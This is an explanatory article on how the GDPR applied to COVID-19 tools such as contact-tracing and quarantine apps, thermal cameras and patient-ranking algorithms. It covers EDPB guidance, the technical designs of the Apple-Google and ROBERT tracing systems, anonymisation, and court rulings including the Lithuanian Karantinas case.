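# Pandemic-era AI tools and the GDPR: what enforcement records show about regulating public-health technology

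## What was deployed during COVID-19 and what the GDPR required

COVID-19 reached Europe in early 2020, and within weeks governments, hospitals, employers and airports were trying out digital tools to slow infections or decide who needed care first. Nearly all of these tools used information about identifiable people, so they fell under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. The GDPR governs the use of personal data in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and it stayed in force throughout the emergency. In each country, an independent public body called the data-protection authority enforces it. During the pandemic, these authorities advised governments on planned tools, suspended some tools already in use and fined the organisations responsible for them.

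### The tools

Contact-tracing apps drew most of the public attention. Phones registered each other over Bluetooth or recorded their location by satellite, and the app warned anyone who had spent time near someone who later tested positive. According to the European Commission's *COVID-19 contact tracing and warning apps*, 22 public health authorities launched an app, and users had downloaded these apps more than 206 million times by July 2022. The service that let the national apps exchange warnings across borders had no participants left by February 2023.

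Most of these apps used a fixed rule to issue warnings. Health authorities set a distance and a duration (the World Health Organization defined a contact as being within one metre for more than 15 minutes), and the software compared each encounter with those numbers. Most contact-tracing apps were not AI in the usual sense, because they did not learn from data. *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chiusi, 2020), a survey of 16 European countries for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, avoids the term "AI" and uses "automated decision-making" instead. Some of the survey's contributors objected to that term too, arguing that a decentralised Bluetooth app, which matches contacts on users' own phones, automates no decision because a health professional or the user is always involved.

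A fixed rule can still be inaccurate. Chiusi reports a test by Douglas Leith and Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin, who applied the thresholds of the Swiss, German and Italian apps to phones on a commuter tram. The Swiss and German rules triggered no warnings, although about half the pairs of phones were less than two metres apart. The Italian rule detected about half of the close pairs but also wrongly flagged about half of the distant ones, which is no better than picking passengers at random.

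Quarantine apps checked that people under a quarantine order stayed at home. Poland made its app compulsory and combined location data with face recognition. Hungary adopted the same system in May 2020. Its use was voluntary there, but people who installed the app risked a fine for missing a check, and those who refused could expect more frequent police visits. Face recognition is machine learning, since engineers train a model on many photographs until it can tell whether two of them show the same person. The location check just compares coordinates.

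Thermal cameras appeared at the doors of supermarkets, stadiums and museums. The basic device again applies a fixed rule, comparing a temperature reading with a threshold. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that Chiusi cites, said such cameras were accurate to within two degrees Celsius at best, and many infected people have no fever. Some units added face recognition. Cameras that detect masks also rely on machine learning, typically a model trained on pictures of covered and uncovered faces, though the model need not identify anyone. Drones are harder to classify because they only carry other equipment. CPO Magazine mentions drones fitted with thermometers, and a police drone that sends pictures to an officer's screen may use no machine learning.

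Other tools counted people without naming them. Rosamunde Van Brakel's chapter on Belgium in the full edition of AlgorithmWatch's survey, *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), describes a system that tracked mobile-phone signals and issued a warning, with a delay of two to three minutes, when an area reached its maximum number of people. It could also distinguish residents from passers-by. In the town of Roeselare, a telecom operator installed cameras that counted people entering and leaving a shopping street so that the police could close it when it filled up. Mobility statistics of this kind are mostly arithmetic, but counting people in video usually requires a trained model.

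Algorithms that rank patients by risk come closest to what most people now mean by AI. Not all of them qualify, because a hospital can rank patients with a fixed table of points for age and illness instead of a model trained on earlier patients' records. Chiusi (2021), in *Tracing The Tracers 2021 report*, counts tools that assess the risk of severe illness among the promising uses during the pandemic. He thinks some of the promising uses may have saved lives, but says nobody can quantify their contribution. Overall, he found insufficient evidence that any of the pandemic's automated tools had been necessary to an effective response.

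The technique a tool uses hardly matters under the GDPR, because Article 2 covers the processing of personal data "wholly or partly by automated means", whether in a spreadsheet or a neural network. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system.

### The terms a judgment turns on

The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the person or body that decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how personal data are processed. A health ministry that commissions a tracing app and fixes its purpose is a controller. A company that runs the app's server on the ministry's instructions is a processor, because it handles the data on the controller's behalf. These roles were not always clear in practice. When Italy's data protection authority examined the national app, Immuni, it told the health ministry to clarify the roles of the developer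 Bending Spoons, of Apple and of Google, according to *Decisions and Recommendations of Data Protection Authorities in Europe* (2021), a country-by-country record kept by the civil-liberties organisation Liberties.

Article 9 gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, known as sensitive data. These include health data, such as a positive test result, and biometric data used to identify someone, such as the facial measurements a quarantine app uses to confirm a user's identity. Processing sensitive data is unlawful unless one of the article's exceptions applies.

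Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis, one of six grounds in Article 6, so a controller of sensitive data must satisfy both Article 6 and Article 9. A health authority that traces contacts can normally rely on a task in the public interest under Article 6(1)(e) and on the public-health exception in Article 9(2)(i). Both depend on a law, which must give the authority its task and, for health data, must also contain specific safeguards, in particular professional secrecy.

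Article 35 requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before starting any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to address them. A national tracing app needs one because it combines health data, mass use and systematic monitoring. If the assessment identifies a high risk that the controller has not mitigated, the controller must consult the data protection authority before launch, and the authority has up to eight weeks to answer, or fourteen in complex cases. Liberties' *One year under COVID-19 contact tracing apps* records that many governments published their assessments only months after launch and that some never did. Late publication is not in itself a breach, because the GDPR does not require controllers to publish their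 assessments, but it left outsiders unable to check whether the assessments had been done before launch.

Data protection authorities enforce the GDPR through corrective measures, which under Article 58(2) include warnings, reprimands, orders, temporary or permanent bans, and fines. Lithuania's authority took one such measure in May 2020, when it suspended a quarantine app.

### An emergency the law had foreseen

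The GDPR already provided for epidemics when COVID-19 arrived. In 2016 the European Union's legislators included "serious cross-border threats to health" in Article 9(2)(i). Recital 46, part of the explanatory preamble, refers to "monitoring epidemics and their spread", as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Recital 46*. Some commentators assumed otherwise in the spring of 2020 and argued that privacy would have to give way to public health. Chiusi notes that a few in Italy wanted to set privacy aside altogether.

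The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, told them in *COVID-19 outbreak and data protection* (2020) that sharing data with a health authority acting within its mandate was "explicitly foreseen" in the GDPR and was not a derogation from it. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, advised that the public interest and people's vital interests could both justify processing data without consent in an epidemic, but that processing health data also required an Article 9 exception.

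The GDPR still limited public-health processing. According to recital 54, such processing should not lead to employers, insurers or banks using the data for their own purposes. Processing also had to be necessary. The EDPS gave the example of an employer that wants to know where staff go on holiday so that it can keep people returning from risk zones out of the office. The employer can get much the same result by telling staff to check the list of risk zones themselves and stay at home if their destination is on it, so it has no reason to collect their travel plans.

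### The guidance of spring 2020

National data protection authorities reacted quickly. The earliest dated entry in *Data Protection Authorities resources by country*, a list compiled by LSTS, a research group at a Brussels university, is Danish guidance from 5 March 2020. Two weeks later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR, issued a common European position.

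The EDPB declared in its *Statement on the processing of personal data* (2020), adopted on 19 March, that data-protection rules "do not hinder" measures against the pandemic. An emergency could justify restrictions on freedoms, provided they were proportionate and ended with the emergency. The EDPB said governments should first try to use anonymous location data from mobile phones, but that even tracking individuals could be proportionate "under exceptional circumstances", with closer scrutiny and stronger safeguards.

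The Commission and the EDPB issued several documents in April 2020, which WSGR Data Advisor's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on COVID-19 Related Data Usage* (2020) lists in order. The Commission issued a recommendation on apps and mobility data on 8 April. An EDPB letter followed on 14 April, and then Commission guidance specifically on apps. On 21 April the EDPB issued two sets of guidelines, one on health research and the other on location data and contact tracing. The second, *Guidelines 04/2020 on the use of location data and contact tracing tools* (2020), became the reference text for tracing apps.

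The EDPB's April 2020 guidance applies the principles of effectiveness, necessity and proportionality. Effectiveness was hard to judge because, as the EDPB admitted, nobody had yet established the conditions under which contact-tracing apps would help. It wanted those conditions settled before any launch and asked developers to define in advance how they would measure success. It called large-scale monitoring of people's contacts a "grave intrusion into their privacy" that was legitimate only if people chose to take part, and it said those who declined should suffer no disadvantage. Contact tracing did not require users' location, so the EDPB said apps should record proximity instead. It also said that nobody should use the apps to police quarantine. The EDPB accepted both centralised tracing, in which an authority's server matches contacts, and decentralised tracing, but noted that decentralised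 designs generally collect less data.

The EDPB added that voluntary use does not make consent the legal basis. Where a public body acts under a mandate laid down by law, the public-interest task fits better, and that law should name the controller, limit further use of the data and, as soon as practicable, set the criteria for shutting the app down. According to Liberties, Poland's authority told its digital ministry nine days later that consent was the only acceptable basis for the Polish tracing app. The guidelines left some room for that position, since they tie the public-interest basis to a legal mandate and accept consent under strict conditions, but governments could still get different answers about which legal basis the same regulation required.

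The guidelines are not law. The EDPB described their technical annex as "neither prescriptive nor exhaustive" and warned that following its criteria would not guarantee compliance, though some go further than the GDPR strictly requires. The guidelines mattered because the authorities that agreed on them also decide cases. On 29 April Italy's authority gave a favourable opinion on the decree behind Immuni because the draft appeared to meet the EDPB's criteria. The guidelines dealt only with location data and contact tracing, so they offered little guidance on thermal cameras, drones and patient-ranking algorithms.

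### Advice before launch, enforcement after it

Article 58 of the GDPR distinguishes supervisory authorities' advisory powers from their corrective powers. Authorities give advice when they send an opinion to a parliament or answer a controller's request for consultation, and the recipient may ignore it. Orders, bans and fines are corrective measures that bind the controller, who can challenge them in court. Authorities mostly give advice before launch and take corrective measures afterward, except for formal warnings, which they issue while the processing is still only planned.

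According to Liberties' record, Belgium's authority gave seven opinions between April and September 2020 on the country's central tracing database and its app. In one of the first, it told the government that the planned database would breach European law and complained that it had been consulted at the last minute. By July the drafters had adopted some of its recommendations but left out others meant to keep the intrusion proportionate. Slovenia's authority urged parliament on 2 July not to make the tracing app compulsory for people in quarantine, but at the end of the month the law still made it compulsory, with fines of €100 to €600. Italy's authority had more leverage because the ministry submitted its impact assessment for authorisation. The authority approved the Immuni app on 1 June and gave the ministry 30 days to address 12 shortcomings.

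Consultation with a data protection authority is therefore weak evidence that it approved an app. Spain's government announced that the AEPD had been part of its app project from the start, but the agency replied that its role had been very limited and that it lacked the information to judge whether the app complied. An authority's silence is no better as evidence, because the authority may not have evaluated the app. Poland's authority declined a request from the national ombudsman to evaluate the quarantine app.

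When an authority does examine a tool, it tends to take the questions in the order below. No GDPR article prescribes this order, but each answer depends on the earlier ones.

1. What data does the tool handle? If nobody can identify a person from them, the GDPR does not apply. If they include sensitive data, Article 9 does.
2. Who is the controller, and who is only a processor?
3. Which legal basis permits the processing, and which exception covers any sensitive data?
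4. Is the tool proportionate? It has to work, no less intrusive means may do the same job, and the benefit must justify the intrusion.
5. What safeguards are in place, beginning with an impact assessment completed before launch?
6. If the tool fails on any of these points, which corrective measure fits the failure?

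## Establishing what data a tool collects

An assessor finds out what data a tool collects by tracing the data from the phone or camera that records it to the last server that keeps a copy. At each stage, the assessor notes what the device records, what it sends and to whom, and how long each holder keeps the data. The assessor also checks whether each holder has other information that could link the data to a name. For example, a random number on a phone may not identify anyone until someone combines it with a laboratory's list of positive tests.

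Technical specifications are a good place to start. In 2020 the EDPB asked governments to publish them for tracing apps, along with the source code. But a specification only describes how the software should behave, so the assessor still has to check what data leaves the phone and what the server logs.

### One user in the Apple-Google system

In spring 2020 Apple and Google added decentralised contact tracing to their phones' operating systems, and health authorities built national apps on top of it. The system closely resembles DP-3T, which Troncoso, Payer and colleagues designed at a group of mostly European universities and described in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (2020). Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) covers the system's cryptographic keys, and its *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification* (2020) covers the radio signals.

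Suppose a user, Anna, keeps her phone on for 14 days and then tests positive. Every 24 hours, her phone generates and stores a random 16-byte number, called the daily key. Each key is independent of the one before, so nobody can work out Tuesday's key from Monday's.

The phone broadcasts a rolling identifier, another 16 bytes that look random, and never the daily key itself. To generate the identifier, it divides the day into 144 ten-minute intervals and encrypts the number of the current interval with a second key derived from the daily one. Anyone who has the daily key can compute all 144 identifiers for that day, but no one can feasibly tell without it that two identifiers came from the same phone.

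Anna's phone broadcasts its current identifier over Bluetooth about four times a second and replaces the identifier at random intervals of 10 to 20 minutes. The broadcast also includes four bytes of encrypted data, which contain the protocol version and transmission strength. It contains no location. Nearby phones scan for broadcasts at least every five minutes and save what they receive, along with the time and the received signal strength.

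On day 9 Anna sits next to Ben on a train for half an hour, and his phone saves about two of her identifiers. When she tests positive five days later and agrees to share her keys, her phone uploads them to the health authority's server, along with the time each became valid. The server adds them to the keys of everyone else who has tested positive, and all participating phones download the list. Ben's phone calculates the 144 identifiers for each key and finds that two of them match those it received on the train. It can decrypt the extra four bytes only after finding a match, and it then compares the signal's strength when sent and when received to estimate how close Anna was. The matching and the distance estimate both happen on Ben's phone, and the server is not sent any record that he had a match.

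| Anna's phone | Per day | Over 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Daily keys generated | 1 | 14 |
| Identifiers that the keys can produce | 144 | 2,016 |
| Identifiers broadcast, at one change every 15 minutes | about 96 | about 1,344 |
| Keys uploaded if she never tests positive | 0 | 0 |
| Keys uploaded if she tests positive and agrees | 1 (16 bytes) | 14 (224 bytes) |

The start times add four bytes per key, so the server receives 280 bytes about Anna in total. Uploading all 2,016 identifiers would have taken more than 32,000 bytes.

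The health authority therefore learns that a phone has uploaded 14 keys, but not whom its owner met or where. However, the upload comes from an internet address, and the app has to prove that the test was real, typically with a single-use code from the laboratory or a doctor. If the authority records the address or the code, it can connect the keys to Anna. The Google specification forbids the server to retain such metadata once it has added the keys to the day's list, but the phone cannot enforce that rule, so an assessor has to check the server.

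Outsiders can learn more about Anna after her diagnosis than before it. While she is healthy, a shopping centre with Bluetooth receivers at every door collects a string of unrelated numbers from her phone. Once the server has published her keys, the centre can calculate her identifiers for a given day, find every door she passed, and check security camera footage for the face that went through at those times. The keys alone do not connect one day's visits with the next, because they change every 24 hours. Ben can work out who was infected without any equipment if his app gives him the date of the contact and he met only one person that day.

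*Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) objected that DP-3T protects the people who receive warnings better than the infected users whose keys it publishes. The objection also applies to the Apple-Google system, because it publishes keys as well.

### France's central server, and apps that record location

France chose a centralised design for its app, StopCovid. The French research institute Inria and Germany's Fraunhofer AISEC developed the app's protocol, ROBERT, and proposed it to PEPP-PT, a European tracing initiative. According to *Demystifying COVID-19 digital contact tracing* (2020), members of PEPP-PT formed the DP-3T group as a decentralised alternative. *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems* (Morio, Esiyok and colleagues, 2022) describes ROBERT and the Apple-Google system as the two most widely deployed.

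Phones in the French system also exchange changing pseudonyms over Bluetooth, but the server issues them. When Anna tests positive, her phone uploads the pseudonyms it has received from other phones, including Ben's. The server identifies the accounts they belong to and calculates the risk of each contact. Ben's phone periodically checks with the server whether he has been exposed.

The server can identify Ben's account as a contact of an infected person before Ben knows he was near one. If Ben later tests positive and uploads his own list, the server holds two overlapping lists and could begin to map who meets whom. The EDPB told operators of centralised systems not to combine contact histories in this way and to delete them after warning the contacts. These rules limit what the authority may do with data it already has, whereas in the Apple-Google system the authority never receives a contact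 history.

An eavesdropper such as the shopping centre learns less under ROBERT. It can still pick up pseudonyms, but no one later publishes a key that would let it link them. *ROBERT* argued that fully decentralised systems face serious difficulties with malicious users, and it also sought protection against curious authorities. However, its design makes the central server a very valuable target. nadim.computer's *Why StopCOVID Fails as a Privacy-Preserving Design* (2020) objected that anyone who compromised the server issuing the pseudonyms could unmask all use of the app in France. The choice between ROBERT and a decentralised design depends largely on whether one distrusts the server's operator or other people with phones more.

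ROBERT's supporters partly accommodated their critics. Castelluccia, Bielova and colleagues (2020), at Inria, proposed a successor called DESIRE, which kept the central architecture but moved most operations to the phone and replaced the pseudonyms with secret tokens for encounters.

An app that also sends GPS positions to a server, as Norway's first tracing app did, exposes far more about its users. At one position every ten minutes, the server would hold 2,016 points on a user's movements after 14 days, even if that user never fell ill. The authority could see where the user sleeps and works and whether they go to a clinic or a mosque, and so could an attacker who copied the database. Deleting the user's name would hardly help, because few people share both the same home and the same workplace. The EDPB considered that nobody can fully anonymise one person's movements over a long period,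 and that this may hold even after making the coordinates less precise or keeping only the places where the person stays for a while.

### Why "anonymous" was usually the wrong word

Both camps called their identifiers anonymous. Google's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy*, an illustrated overview for the public, describes phones exchanging "anonymous identifier beacons", and *ROBERT* relies on "temporary anonymous identifiers". The label is mostly wrong in law, though it is fair in everyday speech, since a stranger who picks up one identifier learns nothing about its owner. Data are anonymous only if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person, and the GDPR then does not apply to them. Data that someone can connect to a person using additional information kept separately are pseudonymised. In ROBERT, that information is on the server that issued the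 pseudonyms. In the Apple-Google system, the daily key is the first piece of it.

The EDPB therefore called tracing identifiers pseudonymous. It added that only a whole dataset can be anonymous, so encrypting one person's record is pseudonymisation at best.

The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines give three criteria for judging whether a dataset is anonymous: whether someone can single out an individual in it, link two records about the same individual, or infer something unknown about an individual with significant probability. These criteria matter for mobility statistics because, under the EU's separate rules on electronic communications, telecom operators may generally give a government location data only if they have anonymised it first or the users have consented. A health ministry that wants to know whether people are obeying a lockdown therefore depends on the operator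 to anonymise the data properly.

Suppose the operator supplies a table showing how many phones moved from each municipality to every other one, hour by hour. A count of 1 for the trip from a hamlet to the regional hospital at three in the morning singles somebody out, and a neighbour who heard the car may know who it was. If the operator also gives each phone a code that stays the same from day to day, the ministry can link Monday's trips with Tuesday's and follow each phone over time. Inference is harder to spot because it can draw on data about a group. If all twelve phones that left the hamlet one morning went to the test centre, anyone known to have left with a phone that morning went there too.

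The usual remedies are to suppress small counts, merge areas and drop the codes, but these can fail when tables are compared. If one table shows 41 phones in a district and another shows 40 in the same district excluding one house, subtracting shows that the house had one phone. The operator also still has the individual records used to make the tables, and the GDPR applies to those records regardless of what the tables show.

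In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft update of earlier guidance that was open for comment until 30 October. The draft keeps the three existing criteria, now called "No Record Isolation", "No Linkage" and "No Inference". A dataset that meets all three can safely be considered anonymous, while one that fails any of them needs further analysis and may still be anonymous. The likelihood of identification must be "insignificant" but need not be zero. It is judged by the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and the people to consider include rogue employees, neighbours, journalists and criminals.

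Two warnings in the draft apply to a ministry that receives mobility tables. The ministry should not rely on nobody having a motive to identify people, since motives change and identification can happen by accident. A contract that forbids re-identification is also weaker than a legal prohibition, so it can only supplement technical protection. If some rows identify people and others do not, the EDPB would treat the entire dataset as personal data unless the holder handles the parts separately.

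### Data that are personal for one holder and not for another

Another question in the 2026 draft is *for whom* the data are anonymous. It comes from a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) unrelated to the pandemic, *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), case C-413/23 P. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, placed Banco Popular under resolution and transferred its shares to Banco Santander. The SRB later invited Banco Popular's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation, and passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a random 33-digit code, and only the SRB could match the codes to names. Five complaints followed because the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte.

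The EDPS, which supervises EU agencies, held that Deloitte had received personal data. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023, but on 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set the annulment aside and sent the case back to the General Court to consider the remaining arguments. The 2025 judgment interprets the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but the Court of Justice reads that regulation's definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's.

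The Court rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymised data remain personal for everyone as long as the identifying information exists somewhere. It held that pseudonymisation can make data non-personal for a recipient that can neither undo it nor identify the people in another way, such as by cross-checking with other data. The Court did not decide whether this applied to Deloitte, because the duty to tell people about the recipients of their data arises at the moment of collection and is assessed only from the controller's viewpoint. The SRB could identify the people whose data it collected, so it should have told them that Deloitte would be a recipient.

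The Court also considered cases where a recipient passes pseudonymised data to third parties. If it cannot be ruled out that the third parties have reasonable means of identifying the people concerned, the data are personal for both the transfer and the third parties' processing of them. Data that look impersonal to their holder can also become personal, indirectly, for that holder when it makes them available to someone who can identify the people concerned.

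This changes little for a centralised tracing system. The authority's server issues the pseudonyms and recognises them when they come back, so they are personal data for the authority. Under the EDPB draft, they are also personal data for a company that hosts the server on the authority's behalf, even if the company cannot identify anyone itself, because the draft assesses a processor's data from the controller's point of view.

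An authority using the Apple-Google system has a better argument that the data it holds are not personal. If it deletes the internet addresses and cannot match the single-use codes to patients, it holds only lists of random keys that it cannot connect to anybody. But it sends those keys to every phone with the app, and some of the recipients can identify an infected user. The shopping centre would probably have to break the law to do so, which under the Court's test normally counts against treating its methods as "reasonably likely", but Ben only has to remember whom he met. The uploaded keys therefore probably remain personal data for the authority as well, under the Court's reasoning about data made available to others. They are also health data, because a phone uploads its keys only after a positive test.

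The ruling makes more difference to later recipients of the data. A research institute that receives a file of old keys, with no Bluetooth recordings to match them against and no access to test records, might hold no personal data. In 2020 the EDPB stated without qualification that pseudonymised data fall under the GDPR. That is still true for the controller that pseudonymised them, but an assessor now has to examine each independent recipient separately. The authority would still have to tell users about the institute when it collected their data. The Commission has since proposed rewriting the GDPR's definition of personal data along the lines of the judgment. National Law Review reports that the EDPB and the EDPS were uneasy about the plan in February 2026.

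### Reading a certificate without storing it

Some tools display personal data without keeping it. From 3 January 2022 the Czech health ministry required organisers of events and operators of certain premises to check that visitors had been vaccinated, had recently recovered or, in some cases, had tested negative. They had to scan the QR code on each visitor's EU COVID certificate with the ministry's app, čTečka. The app showed the person at the door the visitor's name and date of birth, with a green mark if the certificate was valid or a red one if it was not. Another tap showed the rest of the data, including the vaccine, the number of doses and the date of a first positive test. The app displayed these data only temporarily and did not send them anywhere.

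A citizen challenged the measure, and the Czech Supreme Administrative Court doubted whether converting a code into readable text and showing it on a screen fell under the GDPR, and saw no risk of misuse in those two operations. On 5 October 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in *RK v Ministerstvo zdravotnictví* (C-659/22) that the app does process personal data, even though it does not store them. The GDPR defines processing as "any operation" on personal data and lists consultation and use among its examples. The app scans the code automatically, lets the person at the door consult the data, and compares them with the health rules in force. Two months later, in a case about Lithuania's quarantine app, the Court held that using real people's data just to test an app is also processing.

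A developer's claim that a device "stores nothing" therefore addresses only retention, and the GDPR may still apply. However, the ruling does not cover every on-screen display. It concerned COVID certificates, which name their holders, so nobody disputed that the data were personal. If a camera shows a passing figure and a temperature, the assessor must first establish whether anyone can identify the person.

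The CJEU left it to the Czech court to decide whether the checks were lawful. According to Koukal and Ježek (2025) in *Data Protection in the Context of Healthcare*, the Czech court found the measure unlawful because the ministry had not adequately justified it or properly considered privacy, and the text did not explicitly state the purpose for which operators were to process visitors' data.

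## Deciding who is legally responsible: the Lithuanian quarantine app

Once an assessor knows what data a tool collects, they need to find out who decided to collect them. In spring 2020 that could be hard. Lithuania's quarantine app, Karantinas, began with a minister's order and a series of emails. It was released to the public before anyone had bought it, and a public agency and a software company later each denied being its controller. Their dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023) settled the main legal questions in case C-683/21 on 5 December 2023.

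### Eleven days from order to app store

On 24 March 2020 Lithuania's health minister instructed the director of the National Public Health Centre, an agency under the ministry, to organise the immediate purchase of an IT system for registering and monitoring people exposed to the virus. Three days later a person known in the case as A.S., who claimed to represent the centre, emailed a company called IT sprendimai sėkmei (ITSS) to say that the centre had chosen it to build an app for this purpose. A.S. sent further emails about the design, and the centre's director received copies. Other employees of the centre wrote to ITSS about the questions the app would ask.

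A privacy policy drafted during this work named both the centre and ITSS as controllers. Karantinas appeared in Google's app store on 4 April and in Apple's on 6 April. People under compulsory isolation could choose to have the authorities monitor them through the app. It asked for their name, personal identification number, telephone number and full address, so they could be identified without any additional information. It also recorded their latitude and longitude, and asked about their health and whether they were keeping to the isolation rules.

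The centre never completed the purchase of Karantinas. On 10 April, when the app was already in use, the minister told the centre's director to arrange to buy it from ITSS through a negotiated procedure without a public notice. The centre failed to get the funding. On 15 May it asked ITSS to remove all references to the centre from the app. The State Data Protection Inspectorate, Lithuania's data protection authority, opened an investigation on 18 May, and the app stopped operating at the inspectorate's request on 26 May. On 4 June the centre told ITSS that it had ended the procurement procedure.

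It is uncertain how many people used the app. The Court gave a figure of 3,802, which Nicholas Emiliou, the Advocate General who advised it on the case, attributes to ITSS (Emiliou (2023), in *CURIA C‑683/21 liabilities of software developer as controller*). The inspectorate counted 677 people in its press release, which the EDPB republished as *Lithuanian DPA issues EUR 12,000 fine* (2021). ITSS had deleted part of the data, so the inspectorate may have counted only the remaining records, but neither source explains the difference.

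On 24 February 2021 the inspectorate fined the centre €12,000 and ITSS €3,000 as joint controllers. It found that they had breached the GDPR's basic principles (Article 5) and their duties to inform users (Article 13), ensure and demonstrate compliance (Article 24), keep personal data secure (Article 32) and carry out an impact assessment (Article 35). According to the press release, both had intentionally and unlawfully processed data on a large scale, including sensitive data, and the processing had extended to Estonia, Switzerland, India and the United States. ITSS had also disobeyed an instruction to stop processing the data it had collected. The inspectorate did not explain why ITSS still received the smaller fine.

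The centre challenged the decision before the Regional Administrative Court in Vilnius and argued that ITSS was the sole controller. ITSS replied that it had only been a processor following the centre's instructions. The distinction mattered because, of the five articles, only the one on security binds processors as well as controllers. The Vilnius court paused the case in October 2021 and referred six questions to the Court of Justice.

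### Control without touching the data

The Court of Justice held that the centre could be a controller, despite its respectable arguments to the contrary. The centre had never handled any user's data, signed a contract, owned the app or authorised its release through the app stores.

The Court started from Article 4(7) of the GDPR, which defines a controller as the body that "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. It reads those words broadly because a narrow reading would leave people without effective protection. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching from door to door, it had already ruled that a body can be a controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes and so takes part in determining why and how it happens. The body does not need to have given written instructions or been formally appointed as controller.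 The Vilnius court therefore had to look at what the centre had actually done.

The file showed fairly clearly that the centre had commissioned the app for its own task of managing the pandemic by monitoring exposed people, and had intended from the outset that the app would process users' personal data. The centre had also helped decide what the app asked and how it worded the questions. The Court concluded that, in principle, the centre had taken part in determining both the purposes and the means of the processing. Emiliou had distinguished the two more clearly, reasoning that the choice of which data to collect, and from whom, determined the means, while the app's public-health objective and the changes ITSS made to suit the centre's needs determined the purposes.

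The privacy policy named the centre as a controller, but that counted only if the centre had agreed to being named, expressly or by implication. Otherwise a developer could make a public body a controller just by naming it in a privacy policy.

### What the centre could have done to stay out

The Court recognised one exception. A body that commissions an app is not the controller of the processing that follows the app's public release if it expressly objected to the release beforehand, because the processing then cannot be regarded as carried out on its behalf. The Court left it to the Vilnius court to establish whether the centre had objected.

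The judges were stricter here than their adviser, Emiliou, who would have required evidence that the centre had at least implicitly consented to the release. He argued that a body does not become a controller just by starting an app's development or setting its parameters, because it must influence the processing itself and not merely an earlier step. He relied on *Fashion ID*, a 2019 judgment that limits a controller's responsibility to the operations whose purposes and means it actually determined.

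The two tests give different answers when a public body says nothing about an app's release. Under Emiliou's test, an authority that wants to impose a fine has to find facts that amount to the body's consent. Under the Court's test, a body that has shaped the app and then stays silent remains a controller. Emiliou's test fits the text of the GDPR somewhat better, since designing a questionnaire and deciding to release it to the public are separate acts. The Court's test is easier to apply, and it removes an agency's incentive to order a tool, stay silent when it goes live and deny responsibility if it turns out badly.

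The known facts do not help the centre much under either test. Its first recorded attempt to distance itself from the app came on 15 May, 41 days after the launch, when it asked only that the app stop referring to it. Six days after the launch, the minister was still telling the centre's director to buy the app. The judgment gives no sign of an earlier objection, though one could have been lost among the emails. Emiliou thought the centre probably met even his stricter test.

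### Joint control without an agreement

Two bodies that jointly determine the purposes and means of processing personal data are joint controllers, and Article 26 requires them to set out openly who will perform which duties. The centre and ITSS had never done so. The Vilnius court asked whether they could be joint controllers without such an arrangement.

The Court held that two bodies can be joint controllers without an arrangement between them. They must make one once they are joint controllers, so failing to do so may be a breach and cannot be a defence. Otherwise, two organisations could avoid the duties of joint controllers by not making an arrangement.

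Each body must still meet the definition of a controller independently. They can decide together or take separate decisions that converge, as long as the decisions complement each other and each has a tangible effect on why and how the processing happens. Emiliou, following EDPB guidance, had added that the processing should be impossible without both of them. The Court cited that passage of his opinion but left the condition out of its own wording, which might make joint control a little easier to establish. Working together is not enough to create joint control. Emiliou gave the example of two controllers that coordinate a data transfer between themselves but remain separate controllers.

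Joint controllers are not always equally responsible. They may be involved at different stages and to different degrees, and one of them may never see the data. An authority therefore has to assess each body's role separately, so fines as unequal as those the inspectorate imposed are possible.

It remained unresolved whether ITSS was a joint controller. Emiliou found too little in the file to say whether the company was a controller at all. According to the Vilnius court, ITSS's only aim was to be paid for its product, which sounds more like a processor. But ITSS seems to have put the app in the stores without the centre's authorisation, a decision a processor does not normally make.

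### Test data with real telephone numbers

Another company, Juvare Lithuania, ran the national IT system for monitoring infectious diseases and was to receive copies of the data that Karantinas collected. The testers used invented records, except for the telephone numbers, which belonged to employees of that company.

The Court held that the purpose of an operation does not affect whether it counts as processing, so using personal data to test software is processing. Copies of personal data are also personal data. Fictitious data falls outside the GDPR because it does not relate to a real person. A few employees' phone numbers are a minor concern compared with several thousand home addresses, but the same rule applies to a developer who copies a live patient database into a test environment, which is much more dangerous.

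### Fines only for intent or negligence

The Vilnius court also asked whether an authority could fine a controller for an infringement that was neither intentional nor negligent. The Lithuanian government and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, thought that each country could decide. Article 83 requires fines to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, but does not explicitly make them depend on fault.

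The GDPR can be read to allow fines without fault. Article 83(2) lists the "intentional or negligent character of the infringement" among the factors an authority must consider, along with others such as the number of people affected and the steps taken to limit the damage. Listing fault as a factor does not clearly make it a condition for a fine, and Emiliou acknowledged that it could be treated as affecting only the size of the fine.

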